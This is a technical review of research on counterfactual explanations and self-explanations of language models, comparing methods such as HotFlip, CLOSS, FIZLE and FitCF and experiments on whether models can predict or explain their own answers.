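Scoring each candidate takes one multiplication of two lists of numbers, so the method can score the whole vocabulary quickly. The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line, which is a poor assumption when the two words are very different. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps several promising edited sentences at each step and makes another replacement in each. McAleese and Keane kept 15 sentences per step, considered 30 candidates per position, and limited replacements to 30% of the tokens. HotFlip stops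 when the label flips, and it doesn't check whether the new word fits the sentence.

CLOSS (2021) uses a language model to propose words that would fit each position, and searches only among those. It then computes Shapley values for the candidate replacements instead of for the original words. A replacement's score is its average effect when added to different sets of other replacements. This helps with sentences such as "Her acting never fails to impress", where the effect of replacing "never" depends on whether "fails" is still there.

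The other methods use a language model to write the counterfactual. Polyjuice (2021) is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of sentences and counterfactuals, and the user can set the type of edit with a code such as "negation". FIZLE (2024) needs no special training. In its naive version, the user prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-4 Turbo, for a counterfactual. In the guided version, the model first lists the important words and then edits as few of them as it can. These methods have no access to the classifier's gradients, so the language model edits the text without that information about how BERT will respond.

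McAleese and Keane measured validity, similarity and perplexity. Validity is the share of edits that flipped the classifier's label. Similarity is 1 minus the edit distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1, so higher means a smaller edit. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the edited text, so lower values suggest more natural text. A perplexity of 100 means that GPT-2's predictions of the next token were on average as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens.

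| Method | Film reviews: flipped (%) | Similarity | Perplexity | Question pairs: flipped (%) | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63 | 0.86 | 653 | 88 | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96 | 0.75 | 489 | 99 | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35 | 0.53 | 139 | 39 | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88 | 0.70 | 277 | 42 | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85 | 0.72 | 312 | 26 | 0.85 | 80 |

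CLOSS flipped the most labels on both datasets, and the language models wrote the most natural text. GPT-4 Turbo flipped 88% of BERT's labels on film reviews without any information about this particular BERT, but at most 42% on question pairs. McAleese and Keane suggest that for some tasks nobody can reliably tell which tokens matter to a classifier without access to its gradients.

Another possible reason is that an edit counts as valid only if BERT changes its answer, whether or not the correct answer has changed. If GPT-4 Turbo rewrote a sentence so that it no longer answered the question, but BERT kept its label because the same words were still there, the edit would count as a failure even though BERT was wrong. Some of CLOSS's tiny edits may also have changed BERT's answer without changing the correct one. Those are still valid counterfactuals and may reveal a weakness in BERT, but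 none of the three measures separates them from edits that change the meaning. Separating them would require labeling the edited texts by hand.

### Using attribution scores to choose the words

In the guided version of FIZLE, the language model has to name the important words itself. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *FITCF*, tried this with Llama 3 8B on news articles and found that for 64.5% of them, some of the listed words did not occur in the article. They proposed taking the words from an attribution method instead.

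ZeroCF, the simpler method, fine-tunes a BERT classifier for the task and scores each word of a text with gradients, integrated gradients, LIME or SHAP. It then prompts a language model to write a counterfactual, giving it the text, BERT's label and the highest-scored words. FitCF adds worked examples to the prompt. It groups the texts by similarity, picks some from the centre of each group and writes counterfactuals for them with ZeroCF. It drops any that fail to flip BERT's label and uses the rest as examples, ten for news articles and eight for film reviews.

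Wang and colleagues tested three language models on sorting news articles into four topics and on labelling SST-2 sentences. The ranges below run across the four attribution methods:

| Answers flipped (%) | News: FIZLE | ZeroCF | FitCF | Film reviews: FIZLE | ZeroCF | FitCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.5 | 93.5–98.0 | 94.0–96.0 | 95.5 | 94.0–99.5 | 99.8–100 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 49.0 | 51.0–68.0 | 56.0–62.0 | 86.8 | 70.5–93.0 | 89.0–90.5 |
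| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21.5 | 16.7–25.0 | 39.0–77.0 | 92.0 | 85.0–92.0 | 95.0–96.5 |

FitCF flipped more answers than FIZLE in every row of the results table. Wang and colleagues also say that it consistently beat ZeroCF, but its flip rate was higher in only 17 of the 24 combinations of language model, dataset and attribution method, and tied in one.

The examples seem to contribute more to the flip rate than the attribution scores do. With Qwen 72B on news articles, leaving out the important words lowered the flip rate by 2 to 5 percentage points for integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, while halving the number of examples cut it from around 40% to between 14% and 18%. For plain gradients, however, leaving out the words lowered the flip rate from 77% to 41.5%.

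Wang and colleagues also report a strong correlation between the faithfulness of an attribution method and the quality of the counterfactuals it leads to. They ranked four methods on three measures of faithfulness (comprehensiveness, sufficiency and agreement with leave-one-out) and compared each ranking with a ranking by counterfactual quality. The evidence is thin, because two random rankings of four methods match perfectly one time in 24. With three measures on two datasets, the chance of at least one perfect match by luck is about one in five, if the comparisons are independent. The measures that matched also differed between the datasets, with sufficiency matching on news and the other two on film reviews.

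In one experiment, though, the least faithful method flipped the most answers. On news articles with Qwen 72B, plain gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.12, against 0.53 for LIME and SHAP, yet they led to a flip rate of 77%, against 45% for LIME and 39% for SHAP. Gradients did this by prompting edits that were close to rewrites. The number of changed words divided by the length of the text was 0.99 for gradients and about 0.35 for the other methods. Faithful attributions may well help to keep edits small.

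It is also unclear which model these counterfactuals explain. The attributions describe BERT, but Wang and colleagues counted a flip when the language model that wrote the edit changed its own answer. A word that matters to BERT may not matter to Qwen. Their FIZLE results involve only one model, which picks the words, edits the text and classifies it again, so they offer an early look at whether a language model can find counterfactuals for its own answers.

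### Small tables with a known answer

A counterfactual that a language model writes for its own answer is a kind of self-explanation. A clinician might ask what would have to differ for the model to call a patient low risk, and the model might answer that a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 would be enough. This reply is easy to get and read, but to judge whether it gives the smallest change, you need to know the model's answers for all similar patients.

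Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used tables small enough to ask the model about every possible case. Their income task has two columns, age (17 to 96) and education (24 levels), which gives 80 × 24 = 1,920 possible people. They described each person in a short text and asked the model whether that person earns more than $50,000. They could then look up the model's answer for any edited person and find the closest person with the opposite answer. They did the same for house prices (1,600 combinations of area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors) and heart disease (1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol).

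"Closest" depends on a distance, and they used Gower's distance, the average change per column as a fraction of that column's range:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}$$

Here $p$ is the number of columns. Suppose a model predicts that a 30-year-old with an associate's degree earns less than $50,000, and the closest person with the opposite prediction is a 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree. Education changes by one step out of 23 and age stays the same, so the distance is ½ × 1/23 = 0.022. Suppose the model's own counterfactual is instead a 45-year-old with a master's degree. Age changes by 15 years out of 79 and education by two steps, so the distance is ½ × (15/79 + 2/23) = 0.138. If the model predicts "above $50,000" for this person, the counterfactual is valid, but its distance is about 0.12 more than necessary. Mayne and colleagues call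 this difference the excess distance and average it over the valid counterfactuals only.

They asked for counterfactuals in two ways. In the free setting, the prompt asked the model to revise the data so that its answer would have been the opposite. In the minimal setting, it asked for the smallest change that would do this and explained Gower's distance. The results for income were:

| Model | Free: valid (%) | Free: excess distance | Minimal: valid (%) | Minimal: excess distance | Minimal: exactly the smallest (%) |
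|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.5 | 0.150 | 50.0 | 0.015 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 0.139 | 15.2 | 0.031 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89.0 | 0.112 | 10.5 | 0.011 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 92.5 | 0.060 | 10.3 | 0.012 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99.5 | 0.113 | 67.1 | 0.020 | 20.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.5 | 0.151 | 51.5 | 0.026 | 31.1 |
| o3 | 100 | 0.163 | 49.6 | 0.018 | 26.2 |

In the free setting, 97% of the counterfactuals were valid on average, but they overshot by 6% to 16% of the full range. In the minimal setting, validity was 36% for income, about 27% for heart disease and about 20% for house prices. Across all three tasks, the models found the exact smallest change in 14.9% of cases when asked for it and in 2.9% when not. For income alone, the figure when asked works out at about 18%.

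The free counterfactuals were often useless as explanations. When o3 had to change a house's features so that its answer became "above $1,500,000", 46% of the time it returned the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This changes the answer but doesn't show the owner of a modest house which feature kept the estimate down. The minimal counterfactuals have a more serious fault: most of them don't change the model's answer. A clinician who relied on one would wrongly expect a small drop in blood pressure to change the model's assessment.

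Low excess distances in the minimal setting, such as 0.02, are not good evidence that a model can locate the boundary where its answer changes. They cover only valid counterfactuals, and a tiny edit is valid only if the input was already close to that boundary, so the free and minimal averages describe different sets of inputs. A program that always made someone one year older, whatever the model, would rarely flip the answer, but when it did, its excess distance would be almost zero.

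The models' general ability didn't predict their results. Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, matched o3 on income, and the two DeepSeek models, which reason at length before answering, did worst. DeepSeek-R1 70B found the exact smallest change in 19.7% of income cases when it wasn't asked to, but in only 4.2% when it was. All seven models date from April 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

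### When the input is text

Two other studies asked language models to change their own answers on ordinary text, where the true smallest change was unknown. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven models on six datasets, including an income task, and set a target answer that each edited input had to produce. Mayne and colleagues, who used three of the same models, read the study as showing that models typically produce valid counterfactuals, but not how close these come to the smallest change. Wang and colleagues cite it for the point that long-form question answering and open-ended mathematics are especially hard. This makes sense, because editing a maths problem to get a particular number requires solving it backwards, which is harder than switching a sentiment label to its one opposite.

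The study also varied whether the original exchange was still in the conversation when the model judged the edited input. Based on this, Mayne and colleagues always test the edited input in a new conversation, because the earlier answer can bias the new one.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that larger models are much better at editing a text so that their own answer changes. They tested four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion. The models labelled film reviews and judged whether one text entails another in sentence pairs from e-SNLI. Each model classified a text, tried to change the label with as small an edit as possible, and then classified the edited text. The share of edits that changed the model's label rose by about 12 percentage points for each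 doubling in model size. On film reviews, the smallest Llama changed its own label 3% to 6% of the time, and the largest 82% to 96%, depending on the prompt.

Most of that rise happens among the small models. Llama 8B flipped 96.5% of its answers on film reviews when it could see its earlier classification, and Llama 70B flipped 96.0%. In the news experiment by Wang and colleagues, the larger model flipped fewer of its own answers, 21.5% for Qwen 72B against 49.0% for Qwen 32B. But the 32B model's edits changed more words than the article contained (a ratio of 1.14), while the 72B model's changed about a fifth (0.22). A high flip rate can mean that a model edits well, rewrites everything, or has classifications that are easy to change.

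The contrast between tables and text is striking for models of around 70 billion parameters, all of which had prompts that asked for a minimal edit:

| Task | Model | Own answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | Llama 3.3 70B | 10.3 |
| Income | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.2 |
| Heart disease | Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 |
| Film reviews | Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4 |
| Entailment between sentences | Llama 3.1 70B | 87.2 |
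| Film-review sentences | Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.0 |
| News topics | Qwen 2.5 72B | 21.5 |

The first three rows come from Mayne and colleagues, the next two from Kalyvas and colleagues, and the last two from the FIZLE runs by Wang and colleagues. The Llama versions differ, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

One reason is probably the size of the smallest possible change. Adding 500 square feet to a house barely changes the model's estimate. Reviews don't allow such small changes, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes the sentiment a lot. The topic of a news article is harder to change because the evidence for it is spread over names, places and subject matter, and changing one or two words leaves most of that evidence in place.

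The prompts also defined "minimal" differently. Mayne and colleagues asked for a point just past the model's own boundary and gave a formula for the distance. Kalyvas and colleagues defined a counterfactual as an edit that changes the words crucial for the classification, which encourages a model to replace everything that sounds negative. In the example in their prompts, "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This takes seven word edits to an eleven-word sentence, though fewer might have changed the classification. Their closeness measure is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text, so the example would score 0.36 if you count in words.

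On real film reviews, the largest models scored between 0.78 and 0.92 on closeness to the original text. If closeness is the share of words left unchanged, even a score of 0.88 on a 500-word review means 60 changed words, and nobody knows how many of those changes were necessary. Kalyvas and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not measure true minimality.

### Do the edits hit the words people would choose?

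Kalyvas and colleagues also checked the edits against human evidence. Annotators had marked the passages in each text that justify its label. The score, called evidence-supported modification precision, is the share of a model's edits that fall inside those passages:

$$\frac{\text{edits inside marked passages}}{\text{all edits}}$$

If a model changes five words and three of them are in marked passages, it scores 0.6. Marked passages that the model leaves unchanged don't affect the score, because a minimal edit shouldn't have to change all the evidence.

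Larger models scored higher. On film reviews, the average over three prompts rose from 0.33 for the smallest Llama to 0.50 for the largest, and from 0.30 to 0.59 for Qwen. The smallest Llama hardly ever flipped its own answer, yet a third of its edits landed in marked passages, so nearly random editing may score about 0.3. Kalyvas and colleagues don't report a score for random edits, which would show whether this is right.

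They conclude that faithful self-explanations are also more human-aligned, but their data show only that larger models do better on both measures. Larger models could flip more answers because they write better, and their edits could overlap more with human evidence because they read better, without one causing the other. To test the link, the researchers would need to compare the edits that flipped a single model's answer with the edits that didn't. The example in their entailment prompts is also backwards, because it treats "An animal is running outside" as entailing "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field". A model can flip its own answer on a mislabelled pair, but its overlap with human evidence for the correct label then means little.

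One of the three prompts made the model list the important words before editing them, as guided FIZLE does. It gave the highest overlap with human evidence in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the smallest edits in 15 of 20. It flipped more answers than the plain prompt in 11 combinations and fewer in 9, including both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. Listing the words first therefore usually made the explanations more like a person's, but it did not consistently make them more or less faithful to the model.

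### Self-knowledge, search or a misunderstood instruction

A model might fail to give the smallest valid change because it can't predict how it would answer a slightly different question, because it can predict this but searches badly, or because it misinterpreted what the researchers wanted.

Mayne and colleagues did the most to separate these. They had o3 write 20 rewordings of each prompt and tried them on Llama 3.3 70B with house prices. No wording produced counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal, so the failure doesn't depend on one particular wording. They also tried other distance measures and again found 100% validity in the free setting and 12% to 13% in the minimal one. They say this check used house prices, but its row for Gower's distance repeats the income results, so it may have used the income data. A sampling temperature of 1, which adds randomness to the models'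 output, made little difference.

Llama 3.3 70B did have a stable boundary to find on the income question. Across 50 different wordings of the question, its answers changed only in a narrow band, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under all 50. This check covers only one model and one task.

Judging distance wasn't the problem for the models that reason before answering. Given one house and four others, the two DeepSeek models picked the closest one 98.7% and 99.8% of the time, and o3 did so every time. The remaining models picked it 58% to 72% of the time, where chance is 25%, so poor arithmetic may be part of the problem for them.

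DeepSeek-R1 70B did misunderstand the task to some extent, but clearer instructions helped very little. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of its reasoning traces on house prices, and none contained an explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer. The traces often referred to the decision boundary of some other model, although the prompt said "your answer". The researchers then wrote a prompt that spelled out the task in six steps, including predicting its own answer for at least five revised houses. The new traces contained self-predictions, but these often seemed wrong to the researchers, and validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

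Poor search is harder to rule out. The prompts required an answer in a fixed format with no additional words, so the four models that don't reason first had no room to try out candidates. Their results don't show whether they lacked self-knowledge or only the chance to search. The reasoning models had room but may not have used it well. In the one trace printed for the six-step prompt, DeepSeek-R1 calculates the distance for four possible changes, picks the smallest, predicts its own answer for that one only, and stops. An ordinary search would have continued to other candidates and compared the predictions.

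A direct test of self-knowledge would not require the model to search for a small change. The researcher would show the model a house near the boundary, ask what it would answer in a new conversation, and compare this prediction with its actual answer. Mayne and colleagues leave this test to future work. They suspect that training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour. On the evidence so far, I think "LLMs don't know their own decision boundaries" is probably right for these models and tasks, but the experiments are less direct evidence for it than the title suggests.

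The high flip rates on film reviews don't show self-knowledge either. GPT-4 Turbo flipped 88% of the labels of a BERT classifier that it had no access to, which is within the range that the largest models tested by Kalyvas and colleagues reached on their own labels. Anyone who understands film reviews can guess that almost any competent classifier will label an enthusiastic review positive. None of these studies reports testing each model's counterfactuals on the other models, which would be a useful control. If Llama's edits flipped Qwen's answers as often as its own, the edits would reflect shared knowledge of language and nothing specific to Llama.

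A user can treat a model's counterfactual as a first guess and test it by running the edited text in a new conversation. If the answer flips, the user can undo the changes one at a time, keeping each undo that leaves the answer flipped. For the rewritten film review, the user would put "dull" back and run the model again, then do the same with "predictable", and so on. The result may not be the smallest possible edit, because a different set of words might have needed fewer changes. But after a final pass in which no single change can be undone without losing the flipped answer, every remaining change is necessary given the others. The user knows this from the model's answers rather than from its description of them.

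## Predicting a large language model from its explanations

Running a model on an edited text shows only how it answers that text. Nobody can run every input, so an explanation is more useful if it also helps a reader predict unchecked answers. Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help human readers do this. Several groups have since run the same kind of test with language models as the readers, which makes it practical to repeat thousands of times.

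A second model, the predictor, gets the first model's answer to a question and predicts its answer to a slightly different question, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The researchers then ask the first model the new question and count the correct predictions.

### Normalised gain

The raw gain is how much the predictor's accuracy rises with the explanations. A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the raw gain by the largest gain possible:

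$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the raw gain is 9 points and the normalised gain is 9/30, or 30%. A normalised gain of 100% would mean the predictor guessed everything correctly with the explanations, and a negative one means it did worse with them.

Harry Mayne also led the study in which models failed to find the smallest change to a small table. This experiment used tables too, but the models didn't have to invent the changed input. The researchers turned rows of seven public datasets into short descriptions with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave soon. One dataset, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. For the other six, the changed question was another real row that differed in at most two columns. Earlier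 tests often inserted random words or had a language model make up the edits, which can produce medically impossible patients.

The experiment used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, 18 models from 2025 and five predictors. Explanations helped for all 18 models. The raw gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and the normalised gain from 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest and largest model of each family scored as follows, averaged over the predictors:

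| Model | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Raw gain (points) | Normalised gain (%) | All five predictors wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 10.3 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 6.3 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 10.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
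| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 7.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 7.8 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 8.1 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Normalising can change the ranking of models. Claude Haiku has a slightly larger raw gain than Claude Opus, but Opus was easier to predict to begin with and has the higher normalised score.

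The score also depends on the predictor. The three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 points from the explanations, and the two stronger ones gained about 5. The difference remains after normalising, with scores of 33% to 36% for the weaker predictors and 23% to 24% for the stronger ones, although the stronger ones judged fewer pairs.

Explanations help partly by correcting a bias in how the predictors guess, one that a different reader might not have. Without an explanation, the predictors expected the first model to switch answers in 17% to 39% of the cases where it gave the same answer to both questions. Explanations roughly halved this error for the weaker predictors and cut it by about a third for the stronger ones.

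### Larger models and older models

In the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose with every increase in size, from 11.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 35.6% at 32 billion. Gemma 3 rose from 17.5% at 1 billion parameters to 36.5% at 4 billion, the best score of all, and then levelled off. The proprietary families showed no clear trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the middle model of its family, scored 33.8%, well above both Haiku and Opus. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, but that size stops mattering past a modest threshold. More reasoning before the answer also made little difference.

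The ranking of small models depends on the baseline, though. In a second version of the test, the predictor without an explanation didn't see the first model's original answer either, and the smallest Qwen model had the largest gain in its family. That model chose the same label for almost every row of a dataset, so a predictor learned a lot just from seeing one of its answers.

Studies of older models had already found that no single ranking holds. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested explanations on the model that wrote them, without an outside predictor. They asked Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models to explain a classification by editing the text so that the answer would change, listing the important words, or replacing the important words with a redaction marker. They then gave the changed text to the same model in a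 new conversation. An edit passed if the model gave the opposite answer, and a word list or redaction passed if the model could no longer classify the text.

On film reviews, edits were the most faithful kind of explanation for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. The largest Llama 2 model's edits were faithful only on film reviews, while its word lists were faithful only on two of the other three tasks. These models are now several generations old, so which kind was best for each matters less than the finding that a model may give faithful explanations of one kind but not of another on the same task.

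Training can make a model's explanations pass these checks more often. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used leave-one-out to find the most influential word in each text and wrote one-word explanations from it. They then trained two Llama 2 derivatives, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to produce similar explanations. The share of explanations that passed Madsen and colleagues' kind of check rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and explanation type. For the larger model on tweet sentiment, the share rose from 14% to 26% for word lists and from 30% to 60% for edits.

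Only that last score was above 50%. Even the explanations that Doi and colleagues built for training on the tweets passed 30% to 44% of the time. One reason may be that in many texts no single word decides the answer.

### Another model's explanation works almost as well

A gain in prediction doesn't prove that an explanation describes the model that wrote it. Any sensible account of heart disease may help a predictor guess how a sensible model will classify the next patient. Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping each explanation for one that a model from a different family wrote for the same answer:

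| Family (three best models) | Normalised gain, own explanation (%) | Normalised gain, another family's explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

Predictors always did better with a model's own explanation than with another model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predict that an employee will leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasizes the short time in the job, while Sonnet's lists several factors, including low pay. The two models disagree about a similar employee with more education and a longer time in the job. All five predictors guessed the model's answer correctly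 when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

However, in the same table, the other family's explanation delivered 88% to 95% of the gain, which suggests that most of what helps the predictor is reasoning that the models share. The remaining advantage of a model's own explanation doesn't require the model to observe its own workings, because a model that gives time in the job a lot of weight may also tend to write about it.

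The gap is also small enough for details of the calculation to matter. Mayne and colleagues write that they excluded predictors in the same family as either model, but their printed formula excludes only those in the explainer's family. If the formula is right, the two columns come from slightly different mixtures of predictors, and some predictors gain more than others.

Explanations can improve predictions on average even if some of them mislead. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it, and the last column of the first table shows how often this happened. But their definition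 doesn't require that the predictors would have guessed correctly without the explanation, so some of these cases may simply be hard to predict.

The moral dilemmas had the lowest normalised gain of the seven datasets, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B on the dilemmas it was −30.4%, so the predictors did much worse with that model's explanations than without them. Random variation in the models' answers can't account for most of the shortfall from 100%. A perfect predictor that always guessed the most likely answer would reach 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but the measured gains were about 35%.

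### Attributions turned into sentences

The same test can compare an attribution method with a model's own explanation, once the attribution scores are written as sentences. Hong and Roth did this for three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini was the predictor. Each of the 1,204 pairs contained two questions about the same passage, with the second serving as the changed question.

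A version of SHAP for models that generate text scored the sentences of the passage, and then the words within the highest-scored sentence. A fixed template turned the result into an explanation, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the sentence. Other versions gave only the top word, or both the sentence and the word. Another version used a language model to rewrite the selected evidence as one fluent sentence. For comparison, the models also wrote their own explanations, either after answering or as short step-by-step reasoning before answering.

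The gains below are percentage-point increases in how often predictions exactly match the model's actual answer. The last column shows the Llama test repeated with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B, other predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
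| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 17.9 |

Hong and Roth attribute the failure of single words to a lack of context, and their examples show how little a word can add. Asked who patented a high-pressure engine in 1805, a model answered "Arthur Woolf", and the top word was "Arthur". The predictor had already seen the answer, so the explanation only repeated half of it. The top sentence also mentioned that Woolf invented a method in 1804 to reduce the heating and cooling in an engine.

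The fluent rewrite of that sentence kept the patent and dropped the invention of 1804. Such omissions may be why rewriting added so little. The rewriter keeps what is relevant to the original question, but the predictor has to answer a different question about the same passage, for which it may need the dropped half. For Llama, rewriting turned 57 wrong guesses into right ones and 37 right guesses into wrong ones, and left the other 1,110 as they were. Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency.

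The conclusion is plausible, but the combined explanation complicates it. It contains the same sentence as the first row plus one more word, but its gain for Llama is only about half as large. The combined explanation isn't missing any information, so the addition must have confused GPT-5 mini. For DeepSeek-R1, the two explanations helped equally, but not much.

A bigger problem is that the predictor may not have seen the passage. Hong and Roth say it had the original input, but the prompts they print contain the two questions and the model's answer without the passage. In one of their examples, the follow-up question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the predictor guesses 1890. With the model's reasoning about the original question, which happens to mention that the passage doesn't discuss this office, the predictor correctly guesses that the model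 will call the follow-up question unanswerable. If the predictor never saw the passage, a sentence quoted from it helps mainly by revealing part of the text, not by describing how the model reads it.

In one control, a sentence chosen at random from the passage raised Llama's score by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-ranked sentence, so the attribution did select something useful. This may be because many questions in this dataset are near copies of one another, written to look answerable when they aren't, so the sentence behind one answer is often relevant to the next question too. In a second control, the predictor read Llama's reasoning while guessing the other two models' answers and still gained 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 when guessing Llama's own. As with the swapped explanations, most of the benefit came from information about the task.

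Step-by-step reasoning did best by a wide margin in Hong and Roth's experiment, but Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' finished explanations were more useful than their reasoning. The two studies used "reasoning" for different things. Hong and Roth's prompt asked for concise steps, so the reasoning averages 31 to 36 words. The Qwen 3 models' raw reasoning averages 722 words, against 135 for their finished explanations, and the decisive reason may be hard to find in it.

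### Checking claims by running the edited prompt

In these tests, predictors guess answers to questions supplied by a researcher or a dataset. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) instead starts from odd behaviour in ordinary use and looks for its cause. Its system runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model picks out an unexpected behaviour and tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, again collecting repeated responses.

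In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. For the inputs 10 and 2 it returns 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names were misleading Gemma, since the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses when the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone.

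From each investigation, Karvonen and colleagues take up to four tested edits and turn each into a claim that the edit would change the behaviour. Up to two of the claims are true, meaning that the edit moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and up to two are false, meaning that it moved the rate by at most 15. The labels come from repeated runs, so they don't depend on whether the investigating model's theory was right. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigating model had thought each of those edits promising.

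Karvonen and colleagues then gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, the conversation and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models they studied, and the result was the same with predictors from two other companies. The tools usually picked up both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never the link between them. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour. Highlighting a word has the same weakness, and readers who saw "Chicago" in red wondered why it was highlighted.

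They also trained models to predict the effect of edits on their own behaviour. Training improved the predictions a lot, including on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data. But when they trained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's behaviour, each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own, so they found no evidence of privileged access.

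This doesn't directly contradict the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations. In their swap, the outside model had only a single answer from the model it stood in for, while the outside model in the training experiment had been trained on many examples of the other's behaviour. A model may start out better at predicting its own behaviour than another model is, and the other model may be able to catch up with enough examples.

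Training a model to write free-form explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about edits were often wrong. The same explanation can therefore pass or fail depending on the predictor.

### Readers that don't need the explanation

In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* raised a more basic objection, that a language model may get the right answer without using the explanation. In its experiments, a language model sees a description of a classifier's task and, in most conditions, 20 texts with the classifier's labels and explanations. It then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts.

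The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half. A reader that always gave the true label would match the classifier 50% of the time. On several datasets, readers that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 70%, so they shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Three kinds of explanation, including LIME scores, helped three of the four readers only slightly, and for the fourth the pattern reversed. On film reviews, the readers gave the true label almost every time, whatever the prompt contained.

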